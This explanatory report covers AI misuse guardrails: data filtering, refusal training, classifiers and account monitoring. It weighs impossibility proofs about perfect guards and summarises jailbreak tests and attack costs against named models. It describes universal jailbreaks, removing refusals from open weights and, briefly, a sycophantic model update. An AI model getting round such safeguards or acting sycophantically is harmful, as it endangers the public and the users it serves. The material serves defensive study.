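# AI guardrails and public AI knowledge: how far misuse can be prevented

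## What are AI guardrails, and who can switch them off?

AI guardrails, or safeguards, are measures meant to stop an artificial intelligence system from giving help that its developer forbids, such as instructions for a biological weapon, code for a cyberattack or sexual images of children. Some guardrails are part of the AI model itself, which has been trained so that it is likely to refuse such requests. Others are software and company procedures around the model, such as filters, identity checks and staff reviews of suspicious use. Developers rely heavily on guardrails. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all put stronger safeguards on new models after their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025).

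These guardrails depend on the developer being able to apply them, and often it can't. Several companies, many of them Chinese, publish capable models as files that anyone can download. *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, a Scientific American article by Hall, treats the growing popularity of these models as a sign of how limited developer-controlled safeguards are.

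### A model is a file of numbers

A modern AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are the model's weights. In the first and longest stage of training, called pretraining, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little whenever the output is wrong. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

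A trained model is surprisingly portable. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, has 753 billion weights and takes up 1.51 terabytes, or about two bytes per weight, according to Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*. It fits on an ordinary hard drive, though running it takes far more memory than a home computer has. The weights contain everything the model has learned, including its tendency to refuse.

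Fine-tuning is more training of the same kind, on a much smaller set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images. Developers use fine-tuning to turn a pretrained model into an assistant that answers politely and declines certain requests. But fine-tuning can also change a model's behavior in other directions, because anyone who has the weights can change them again by training on different examples.

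Who can switch off a model's guardrails therefore depends mainly on who holds its weights. A hosted model stays on its provider's servers, and users reach it through an app, a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Between the two, some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model through the API, which changes the weights without giving customers possession of them. "Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open-source" because, as Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* points out, a company can publish the weights but keep the training data and the model's history to itself.

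Hosted models are still stronger than open ones. In October 2026, the top eight models on one widely used ranking were all closed, and open models were a few months behind, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

### The layers, in the order a developer adds them

**Data filtering** happens before the model is trained. The developer removes dangerous material, such as papers on making viruses more transmissible, from the pretraining data so that the model never learns it. This is difficult because the data come from across the internet in many languages, and whether a document is harmful depends on who reads it and why. Filtering also seems to work better for whole fields of technical knowledge than for simple behaviour. Bengio and colleagues say it may prevent a model from helping with weapons development but mostly doesn't prevent offensive text.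 Hacking is hard to filter out because attackers want largely the same coding skill that makes a model worth paying for.

**Refusal training** teaches a model to decline forbidden requests that it may well be able to answer. In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to favour highly rated ones. Developers then try to get past the refusals, collect the inputs that worked and train the model against those too. This training makes the model less likely to share forbidden knowledge but doesn't remove it. An input that gets past the guardrails and obtains the forbidden help is called a jailbreak. Most jailbreaks work for only one question or a few. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines a universal jailbreak as a recipe that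 takes no skill to apply and converts any question into one the model will answer as fully as if it had no safeguards.

**Classifiers** are programs, separate from the model, that check its inputs and outputs. Clymer and colleagues describe two used by a hypothetical but typical developer. An input classifier examines every request and rejects harmful ones before they reach the model. An output classifier then reads the request and the answer together and blocks what the first one missed. Both log the incident. Anthropic runs such classifiers on its servers, though *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of vendors' documented controls, found no full public list of what they block and no documented way to appeal. Classifiers use extra computing power and some attacks get past them, but Bengio and colleagues still rate filtering of inputs and outputs as very effective against misuse.

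**Account checks and monitoring** apply to the user. "Know your customer" rules, which AI companies borrowed from banking, tie an account to a real identity so that a ban has consequences for the user. In Clymer and colleagues' scheme, repeated suspicious requests lead to a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban. In egregious cases, staff review the record and report the user to the authorities. The newsletter *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting security flaws. The checks are weaker when another business builds an app on a hosted model. OpenAI recommends that such businesses verify their users, but *Beyond Training* classes this as advice that the platform does not enforce.

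**Limits on agents** apply to AI systems that use tools to do things like run code, edit files, browse the web or send messages. The usual limit is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where the agent's actions cannot affect anything important. The operator can also require a person's approval for risky steps, or check each tool call before it runs. All of these measures have drawbacks. For example, a sandboxed agent cannot do jobs that require acting outside the sandbox, and people who approve actions all day tend to trust the agent too much.

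Each layer misses some harmful requests, so developers stack them in the hope that one will catch what another lets through. If refusal training and a classifier each miss one harmful request in ten, together they miss one in a hundred, provided that they fail independently. But an attacker searches for inputs on which both fail.

### Who controls each layer

The table assumes that the attacker uses the model directly. The attacker is a customer of a hosted model, runs a downloaded model on their own or rented machines, or, in the last column, builds a model from scratch.

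| Layer | Hosted model | Downloaded model | Model the attacker builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Developer | Developer at first; the attacker can train the missing material back in, at a cost | Attacker |
| Refusal training | Developer | Attacker | Attacker |
| Classifiers on requests and answers | Developer | Attacker | Attacker |
| Account checks and monitoring | Developer | Attacker (there is no account) | Attacker |
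| Limits on agents | Developer in its own products; attacker in an agent they build on the API | Attacker | Attacker |

The developer loses most of its control between the first column and the second. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. A developer can release a filter with the weights, but users can choose not to run it. Refusal training is part of the weights, so it protects against misuse by users who never try to remove it, but anyone willing to fine-tune the model can take it out. Nobody can monitor what people do with the model on their own machines.

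The developer also cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update had made its hosted model GPT-4o sycophantic and prone to encourage self-harm, it went back to the earlier version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but the copies people have already downloaded keep working.

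Data filtering is harder to undo than other guardrails because a model that never learned a subject has no hidden knowledge for a few rounds of fine-tuning to release. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtered models withstood such attempts far longer than models with safeguards added afterwards. However, someone with the missing material and enough computing power can still teach it to the model.

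In the hosted column, the entry for agents is split because a customer who builds an agent on a hosted model writes the agent's rules. OpenAI, for example, supplies a toolkit with places for checks on inputs, outputs and tool use, and the customer decides what the checks forbid. The provider still sees the requests, so it keeps control of the other layers. The whole column holds only while the weights stay secret. A thief who copied them would have the same freedom as someone who downloads a model, but with a better model. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to keep out the most capable attackers.

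An attacker who trains a model, the case in the last column, inherits no guardrails. What training a model requires, and how much of that published research provides, are separate questions from guardrails.

### Three kinds of attacker

So far, "attacker" has meant anyone from a teenager to an intelligence service, which is too broad. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline for developers, distinguishes attackers in the chemical and biological field by their scientific expertise, time, access to materials, and ability to access models and bypass safeguards. The same criteria can be used for other kinds of misuse.

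A curious novice has little expertise, money or patience. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with almost no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, and they count an attempt at large-scale harm as serious only if it takes at least two weeks of effort. Most people who test a guardrail out of curiosity will stop long before that. A skilled criminal group has money, patience and some members with expertise. It can keep looking for a jailbreak after a novice would quit, or download an open model and fine-tune it. A state has expert scientists, specialised facilities and a large budget. It may be able to steal the weights of a hosted model or train its own, so commercial guardrails will seldom stop it.

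Guardrails mainly stop novices, and it's reasonable for a developer to design them with novices in mind. The safety argument that Clymer and colleagues construct explicitly covers only novices. But one competent person can strip the guardrails from an open model and post the result, and a novice then needs only to download it. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. For open models, a novice's own ability is therefore a weaker guide to whether they can get past the guardrails.

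### What "unhackable" could mean

People who ask whether AI can be made unhackable may have any of three things in mind, and the answers need not agree.

The strictest meaning is that no input, however long or clever, gets the forbidden help. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that its scientist Apostol Vassilev has published a mathematical proof that conventional security models can never make AI completely immune to attack. How much such a proof rules out depends on its assumptions. People still buy locks, though few locks meet this standard.

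A weaker meaning is that every attack takes more money or time than the attacker is willing to spend. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the money, as what a budget-conscious attacker would spend testing a pool of candidate jailbreaks until one proves reusable. The estimate rises with the cost of each attempt and the rarity of working jailbreaks. It also rises because confirming that a jailbreak works reliably is harder than finding one that works once. Clymer and colleagues measure time instead. They propose paying a red team, a group of friendly attackers, to get harmful requests answered, and recording how many succeed after how many hours. The developer then compares those hours with the time a novice would be willing to spend. If beating the safeguards takes longer than the model's help would save, the novice gains nothing by using it. In their hypothetical example, the developer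 also buys jailbreaks on the black market whenever the price drops to something a novice might pay. A criminal group, however, may easily afford a price that a novice won't pay.

The last meaning is that no attack goes unnoticed. Jailbreaks happen, but the provider sees them, bans the account and fixes the weakness. In the scheme Clymer and colleagues describe, new jailbreaks go into the training data and the defences update every 24 hours. This can work well against a long project such as building a weapon, which needs many answers over weeks, because each request is another chance to catch the person making it. It helps less where a single answer does the damage, and some misuse looks too much like ordinary work for a monitor to detect.

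A downloaded model lacks this kind of security from the first day. Attackers can fail repeatedly in private, and Bengio and colleagues warn that what attackers learn may also expose weaknesses in similar hosted models. The cost of retraining the model is still a barrier, but a smaller one.

How far misuse can be prevented therefore depends on the answers to three questions. The first is whether guardrails can withstand attacks well enough to matter while the developer still runs the model. The second is what changes when the model's weights are public, along with the papers that explain how to build such models. The third is what happens as AI spreads into ordinary work and a growing number of users, including a few attackers, keep probing the same defences.

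## Has it been proved that no guardrail is unbreakable?

Computer scientists have proved this only in a limited sense. For some rules, no guardrail can block every forbidden answer and also let every permitted one through. NIST and parts of the press have reported a proof that every guardrail lets some forbidden answer through, but computer scientists have not proved that. The difference matters because a developer can always make a guardrail stricter, though it will then refuse more harmless requests.

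The most careful treatment of this question is *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026), a technical report that Santa Clara University's Sustainable Systems Laboratory published in November. Most of the underlying mathematics comes from work on the limits of computation that Kurt Gödel, Alan Turing and Henry Rice published between 1931 and 1953. Amer and colleagues work out what those results do and don't imply for the guardrails on a language model.

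### Sound, permissive and exact guards

The mathematical model has three parts. The generator represents the language model. It takes a prompt and some random choices and produces an output, a finite string of characters. The policy is a set of forbidden outputs. The guard is a program that takes a prompt and an output and either blocks the output or passes it. It can be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a second language model, as long as it always finishes and returns a decision.

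A guard is *sound* if it blocks every forbidden output, *permissive* if it passes every permitted output, and *exact* if it does both. It is easy to make a guard sound by blocking everything, or permissive by passing everything, but neither guard is useful. People who ask for a perfect guardrail presumably want an exact one.

Amer and colleagues prove that, for a model that can produce every finite string, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can determine in finite time whether any given string is forbidden. If the policy is undecidable, every guard is wrong about infinitely many outputs. A sound guard then blocks infinitely many permitted outputs, and a permissive guard passes infinitely many forbidden ones.

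### How the proof works

Half of the theorem is immediate. If an algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden, a developer can use that algorithm as the guard.

For the other half, suppose someone has an exact guard and wants to know whether a particular string is forbidden. The guard also needs a prompt, which they can find by running the model on each combination of prompt and random choices in turn until it produces the string. This search always ends, because the model can produce every string. They then give the guard the prompt and the string, and it blocks the string if and only if the string is forbidden. The search and the guard together make an algorithm that decides the policy, so an undecidable policy has no exact guard.

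If a policy is undecidable, any guard for it must be wrong about infinitely many strings. If a guard were wrong about only 40, someone could write down the right verdict for each and check that list before running the guard. The corrected guard would then decide the policy, which is impossible. The same argument works for any finite number of errors, so a developer who patches mistakes one at a time will never run out of them.

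A list of banned phrases is a decidable policy, because a very simple program can scan an output once and determine whether it contains any of them. An exact guard therefore exists, and it takes little computation. It's still a poor defence, because the harm usually comes from the meaning of the text, and an attacker can ask for the same content in other words.

A policy against programs that do harm when run, such as by deleting the user's files, is undecidable, meaning that no guard can apply it correctly to every program. Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. For any program Q, we can write a new program that runs Q without letting it affect any files, then deletes the user's files if Q stops. The new program is harmful exactly when Q stops, so a guard that judged all such programs correctly could be used to determine which programs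 stop, which Turing proved impossible.

These hard cases can be short. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. A test run of a million steps finds nothing wrong, but it doesn't prove that the next step is safe. Anyone who watches a harmful program for long enough will eventually see it do harm, but no checking procedure can approve every safe program without also approving some harmful ones.

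It is less clear how this applies to a recipe for a biological weapon, which does harm through a person who reads it and acts on it. Amer and colleagues prove an undecidability result about recipients, but only for an idealised recipient that carries out any instructions exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They add that this is not a theorem about persuasion, and it applies to a real person only if that person would follow encoded instructions in the same way. So the theorem doesn't establish that "instructions for a biological weapon" is an undecidable category. Whether it is undecidable has no definite answer until someone specifies exactly which texts belong to it.

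### What the theorem leaves possible

Real models have a maximum output length, so they cannot produce every finite string and the theorem does not apply to them directly. A length limit leaves finitely many possible outputs, so a table of the forbidden ones would in principle be an exact guard. Nobody could write out that table for a policy about meaning. Using only 26 letters and the space, there are about 10^143 possible replies of 100 characters, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For an undecidable policy, there is also no general algorithm that can take a length limit and produce the matching guard. But Amer and colleagues add that a particular system with a length limit may still have an exact guard, and even one that needs little computation.

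Pérez-Acle finds something similar for programs with a time limit. If a rule covers only what a program does in its first so many steps, a gatekeeper can check any program by running it for that long. But any gatekeeper that is always right must take nearly that long on some programs.

The theorem also doesn't account for how often outputs occur. A guard can be wrong about infinitely many strings that no user will ever see. Amer and colleagues show that for every policy, decidable or not, there is a guard that never lets a forbidden output through and wrongly blocks fewer than one output in a thousand in ordinary use. The guard uses a finite set of outputs that makes up 99.9% of ordinary use. It passes the permitted outputs in that set and blocks everything else. But someone has to judge each output in the set correctly, and for an undecidable policy no single algorithm can do that for every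 set.

Pérez-Acle's simulations point to the same conclusion. They covered 2.2 million random programs, along with programs built specifically to defeat the gatekeeper, and the difficulty was "adversarial rather than typical". Hard cases are usually made deliberately rather than arising by accident.

Developers can also get exactness by watching a program's actions instead of judging its text. A monitor, as Amer and colleagues use the term, observes a program while it runs and can stop it before its next action. An exact monitor exists if the harmful actions form a fixed list and the monitor sees every action and can stop each one. For example, a monitor can block a command to delete the user's files, even though no guard can always tell from a program's text whether it will ever issue one. This favours controlling what an AI agent does, such as by checking each tool call, over trying to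 predict what its code will do.

The monitor loses this advantage when the harm is in the content of a message. It can detect that the agent is about to send something, but it then has to determine whether the text is harmful, which is the same problem the guard faces. Some harmful programs also use only ordinary operations, such as writing a file, and do harm through what they write. Both guards and monitors work only while the developer runs them, since someone who downloads a model can remove them.

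### What an attacker does to the average

A low average error is reassuring only if nobody is looking for the errors. To account for attackers, Amer and colleagues put a lower limit on the expected loss from a single use of a model:

expected loss per use ≥ α × σ × λ

Here α is the probability that the use comes from an attacker, σ is the probability that the attacker then gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ is the least damage that such an output does. The formula assumes that no use has a negative loss, so the benefits of ordinary use do not cancel the damage.

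Suppose, using made-up numbers, that one use in a million comes from an attacker, that one attack in a hundred succeeds, and that each success does at least $1 million of damage. The expected loss is then at least 0.000001 × 0.01 × $1,000,000, or one cent per use. A service with 100 million uses a day would face about 100 attacks a day, of which one would succeed, for an expected loss of at least $1 million daily. If attackers improve until half of their attempts work, the expected loss rises to at least $50 million a day. Attacks would still succeed in only one use out of two million, so a developer who tracked only the average over all uses would hardly notice the change.

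This formula is mathematically simple, and it also holds for decidable policies. It is useful because it separates quantities that different safeguards affect. Account checks can lower α, better guards lower σ, and precautions in the outside world lower λ. The theorem about exact guards doesn't determine any of the three numbers. A sound guard has a σ of zero, but a guard with a σ of zero isn't necessarily sound, because it may stop one attacker every time and still fail against another.

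### Does some prompt always get through?

The best-known impossibility claim is much stronger than the theorem about exact guards. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) concludes that for any policy, some adversarial prompt will evade it. Vassilev's article was published in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026, and in June NIST announced that the result implies an attacker who keeps looking can always find a prompt that makes an AI system ignore its rules. The trade press reported this as proved, for example in Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026).

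The proof in the 2025 preprint does not support the conclusion. It starts with the set of prompts that a policy forbids and blocks. Vassilev argues that this set is infinite because anyone can turn a blocked prompt into a longer one. Vassilev then introduces a checker, a program that takes a statement and a proposed proof and accepts only if the statement is true and the proof is valid. The aim is to find a true statement that the checker can never accept.

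Vassilev uses the statement that every program that outputs a certain prompt x is longer than n bits. This must be true of infinitely many blocked prompts, because there are infinitely many blocked prompts but only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each program outputs at most one prompt. A program could search through blocked prompts and possible proofs until the checker accepts the statement for some x, and then output that x. The number n appears in this program only once, and writing it down takes about log₂ n bits (20 bits if n is a million), so for large n the program is shorter than n bits. If the search succeeded, the program would output a prompt that no program that short can output. That is a contradiction, so the search never succeeds and the checker never accepts any of these true statements.

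This is a version of an argument that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974, and it's a good one, but it concerns how far a prompt can be compressed. The statement that the checker cannot verify is about the shortest program that outputs x, not about whether x is forbidden or whether the guard blocks it. Every x in the proof comes from the set of prompts that the policy already blocks, and the argument never produces a prompt that gets through.

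Every step of Vassilev's argument applies to a guard that blocks every prompt, yet no prompt evades that guard. The set of blocked prompts is infinite, and there are true statements about those prompts that no checker can verify. The argument also applies to a guard that blocks every prompt containing a certain phrase, and if the policy forbids exactly those prompts, no forbidden prompt evades that guard either. A proof that some forbidden prompt must get through would need at least the further assumption that the guard lets permitted prompts pass, which Vassilev's theorem does not include.

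Vassilev also extends the theorem to real models, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length, but this extension has its own problems. If short programs can output all the blocked prompts, the statement about x is false for every one of them. Vassilev counts this case as satisfying the theorem because the checker never accepts the statement, but the theorem requires a *true* statement that the checker cannot accept. A length limit also makes the number of prompts finite, so a table could in principle give the right verdict on each. Vassilev correctly points out that there are not enough resources on Earth to test every prompt that fits, but this is a practical limit and doesn't rule out such a table in principle.

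As of early December 2026, no published reply seems to have tested the proof. Amer and colleagues discuss about a dozen related results but don't cite this proof.

The conclusion could still be true of every guardrail now in use. Vassilev also argues informally that human language offers practically endless ways to express a request, that a guardrail has a finite set of rules, and that researchers keep finding new attacks. This is decent evidence about existing systems. Vassilev's advice to keep searching for weaknesses, update the guardrails continuously and prepare to recover quickly is sensible with or without a proof. The closest claim with a sound proof comes from Amer and colleagues, who show that if a model can produce every string and the policy is undecidable, a guard that never blocks a permitted output will pass infinitely many forbidden ones.

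### When the filter is cheaper than the model

Amer and colleagues set no limit on how long a guard can run, but a provider will run a filter on every request only if it is fast and cheap. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) ask what a filter can do if it has much less computing power than the model it protects and no access to that model's internals.

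They prove that for some models there are harmful prompts that no such filter can tell apart from innocent ones. They also require the filter to accept innocent prompts with high probability, which rules out a filter that blocks everything. The result depends on the cryptographic assumption that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to set but take a chosen amount of computation to solve, with no shortcut. Researchers proposed the first in 1996, based on a calculation that they believed nobody could speed up by doing its steps in parallel.

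Ball and colleagues defend the assumption that the filter is weaker than the model by arguing that a developer with a trustworthy filter as powerful as the model could use the filter in place of the model. They also prove versions of the result for stronger filters, which may use any practical amount of computing time, but in those versions the model cooperates with the attacker through a cryptographic key.

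Ball and colleagues prove that, for some model and some standard of harm, no efficient filter can separate harmful answers from safe ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model does. The result holds even though filtering answers seems easier than filtering prompts, because the filter has access to what the model wrote. They note that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise, so the result matters only where harm is hard to recognise.

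The result is limited to "some models". Ball and colleagues construct the model that defeats the filter, and they acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived. They have not shown that any model now in use is like this. They argue that flaws which look artificial in theory have turned up in practice before. In 2016, attackers stole more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts through a weakness that people had regarded as a theoretical edge case. This is a reason to take the result seriously, but it doesn't show how likely the problem is in a commercial chatbot. The result does rule out a general guarantee that an external filter that uses little compute will make any model safe, whatever the model's internal workings.

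### Forbidden help from permitted parts

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, found that even an exact guard might not prevent the harm. An attacker can obtain several permitted outputs and assemble them into something that the policy forbids. The guard judged each output correctly, so making it more accurate would not help. Amer and colleagues leave this case outside their analysis, because their guard judges one output at a time.

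The attacker needs to know how the parts fit together. This should make the approach harder for a novice than for someone with training, though Glukhov and colleagues warn that the model may sometimes supply that knowledge too. A provider that keeps records can look for the pattern across a user's requests, which a filter that checks one request at a time cannot do.

Three years before Amer and colleagues, Glukhov and colleagues also used Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can decide which programs a model should be allowed to output. They noted that the main limitation of this result is that real computers have finite memory and real outputs have finite length, so they proved another result for outputs of limited length. They counted an output as forbidden if its recipient could recover forbidden content from it. They showed that if the guard has no information about what the recipient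 can recover, and the model follows instructions perfectly, the only consistent policies are to forbid every output or to forbid none.

This is consistent with the point that a table of forbidden outputs is an exact guard whenever length is limited, because the policies differ. Amer and colleagues work with a fixed set of forbidden strings, so a string's status never changes. Under Glukhov and colleagues' rule, whether a string is forbidden depends on who receives it, and no table of strings contains that information. Their rule is probably closer to what people want from a guardrail, since a text is dangerous only if somebody can use it.

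As one remedy, Glukhov and colleagues consider letting the model return only outputs from a pre-approved list. This prevents unexpected answers but gives up most of what makes a language model useful. They mainly recommend adding ordinary computer security, such as access controls and user monitoring, rather than relying on better classifiers alone.

Knowing the user also matters because the same advice can help both attackers and defenders. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026), by Ida Mattsson, Vincent Conitzer and colleagues, models this as a game between an attacker, a defender and an AI that gives public advice, and proves that helping the defender involves a fundamental trade-off as long as the advice is public.

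### The cost of an attack

None of these proofs shows how hard it is to break a particular guardrail. If a policy is undecidable, a guard enforcing it is certain to make errors, but an attacker might need a minute or a decade to find a useful one. Vassilev notes that the argument in the preprint doesn't include a method for constructing adversarial prompts. Ball and colleagues come closest to an estimate. In their construction, producing a harmful prompt takes about as much computation as producing an innocent one, but they designed the model to be vulnerable to this attack. For a model that people use, testers have to measure how likely an attacker with given resources is to succeed.

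## How well do guardrails hold on hosted models?

The guardrails on the best-defended hosted models can take an expert hours to break, but those on some other hosted models fail within minutes. By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading AI systems, had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the forbidden answers it got this way were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

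AISI's best evidence that guardrails are improving comes from tests of two leading models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. Its testers looked for a universal jailbreak that would get each model to answer questions about biological weapons. An expert needed 10 minutes to find one for the older model and more than seven hours for the newer one, a roughly 40-fold increase. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

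The 40-fold figure compares different kinds of work. Finding and applying an attack that was already public took 10 minutes, while inventing a new one took seven hours. Part of the increase may therefore come from the newer model's developer fixing a known weakness. Seven hours is also only a working day for a skilled attacker. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's testing, Davies calls attack time "a pretty rough metric" and says that attackers have become more sophisticated every time defenders have made progress.

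When AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The main difference was how much work developers had put into their defences. Davies reports that the team took anywhere from about 30 minutes to five hours to break the latest models from different companies.

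### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, California, estimated the cost in dollars in July 2026. Its researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. They chose 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed the other 500. The researchers tried the attacks on leading models from four companies, through paid interfaces open to any customer.

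FAR.AI tested attacks on 360 requests for dangerous help, split evenly across five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. To limit costs, it first tried each attack on a small sample of requests from one field. If the attack worked on at least half of them, FAR.AI tried it on a larger sample, and if it worked on half of those, on all 72 requests in that field. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least three quarters of the 72.

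| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

More than three quarters of the expert's attacks worked as universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5, the model from Elon Musk's company. Finding one by random search cost about $24 for cyberattacks, the field where the model was weakest. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the results, adds that anyone could find the building blocks of some working jailbreaks by searching the web for about 15 minutes.

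The $14,000 figure is FAR.AI's estimate of the least an attacker using its method would probably have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. Finding none among 1,000 random attacks doesn't rule one out, because even if three in every thousand possible combinations worked, a sample of that size would miss all of them about 5% of the time. The true cost could be much higher, or the method might never find one.

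The test probably undercounts jailbreaks. FAR.AI used automated graders, and when its staff checked 600 answers by hand, they found that the graders had missed 24% of the successful jailbreaks and counted 2% of the failed ones as successes. FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, including an automated one that AISI researchers published in February 2026. FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible.

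The graders checked that answers were specific and relevant, but not that they were correct. Earlier research found that jailbroken models give worse answers, which would protect the public somewhat even after the guardrails failed. *AI Security Leaderboard*, the full report on the test, cites newer research suggesting that this effect disappears as models become more capable. The dollar figures also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what a real attacker would pay.

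AISI's record of breaking every system is compatible with two models surviving FAR.AI's test, because AISI's experts can spend hours on one model and change their approach as they learn, while FAR.AI ran a fixed set of attacks. Results also depend on how success is defined. The networking company Cisco got biological weapons information from major chatbots within five turns of conversation, with success rates of up to 88%, and found no model fully resistant (Constantin, 2026, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*). A few bad answers are enough to keep a model from being fully resistant, even if no jailbreak works on three quarters of requests.

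FAR.AI intends to update the leaderboard as companies release new models, but as of early December 2026 it does not seem to have published newer results. The companies also differed in its earlier tests, which found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two models whose guardrails held. Grok 4.5 improved on Grok 4.3 in biology, where the number of universal jailbreaks the expert found fell from 10 to zero, but it did no better in the other four fields.

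### A model that refused everything until someone tried

In May 2026, FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, through DeepSeek's own hosted service, where the company could have protected it with classifiers and account checks. The model refused every dangerous request the testers made directly. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) also reports three attacks that took about 15, 45 and 150 minutes of work. Each succeeded on more than 99% of requests overall and on at least 98% in every field tested.

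The 15-minute attack worked every time. Someone had written it for an earlier DeepSeek model and shared it on social media, and it worked on the new model without changes. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. These results suggest that DeepSeek's hosted service either had no classifiers for these subjects or had classifiers that missed almost everything.

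In November, FAR.AI found the same pattern in a newer Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model gave harmful help on 0.3% of direct requests and on as many as 99.4% under attack (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*). Both models would have appeared very safe in a test that used only direct requests. Such a test measures whether the developer has trained the model to refuse, but gives little information about how well the refusals withstand attempts to get around them.

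### How layers of classifiers raised the cost

AISI attributes the gains on the best-defended models to extra layers of safeguards. Companies trained their models to reason about safety rules before answering, added classifiers that check conversations in real time, and worked harder to find and fix universal jailbreaks. Anthropic put its Constitutional Classifiers on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent with several layers of defence that July. FAR.AI thinks the strong results in its own test come from more than a year of work on such systems.

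Anthropic describes how its classifiers work in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The researchers start with a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content that are allowed and forbidden. A language model uses the list to write many examples of harmless and harmful conversations, including translations and imitations of known jailbreaks. The researchers train one classifier on these examples to check requests and another to check answers. When a new type of attack appears, they can revise the list and generate new training examples without retraining the main model.

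The answer classifier checks the reply as the model writes it, so it can stop the reply partway through. It can still catch the answer to a disguised request that got past the first classifier, because that answer has to be useful to the attacker.

In Anthropic's automated test with 10,000 jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded against a model without classifiers and 4.4% against the same model with them. The classifiers increased the computing required by about 24%. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version. Within a week, four people had passed all eight levels of the challenge, and one of them had a universal jailbreak.

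*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a stronger version that uses less compute. It evaluates each answer together with the conversation that led to it, since an answer can look innocent on its own. A classifier that needs little compute checks all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more. The system also uses probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal activity instead of its text.

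Probes are useful because a model has to decode a disguised request to answer it, and the decoded meaning may be detectable in the model's internal activity even if the text looks harmless. The proof that some models can defeat any low-compute filter doesn't cover probes, because it assumes the filter has no access to the model's internal activity.

FAR.AI also recommends monitoring the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Users normally don't see this reasoning, so developers don't have to train models to follow users' style or format requests in it. A monitor may therefore find plain evidence of a harmful answer in the reasoning even when the final answer is encoded.

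According to FAR.AI, every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack for which defences already exist. This is partly because it chose mostly public techniques for the test. But the finding still means that the companies with the weakest results could improve a lot by copying what their competitors already do.

### Why biology gets the most protection

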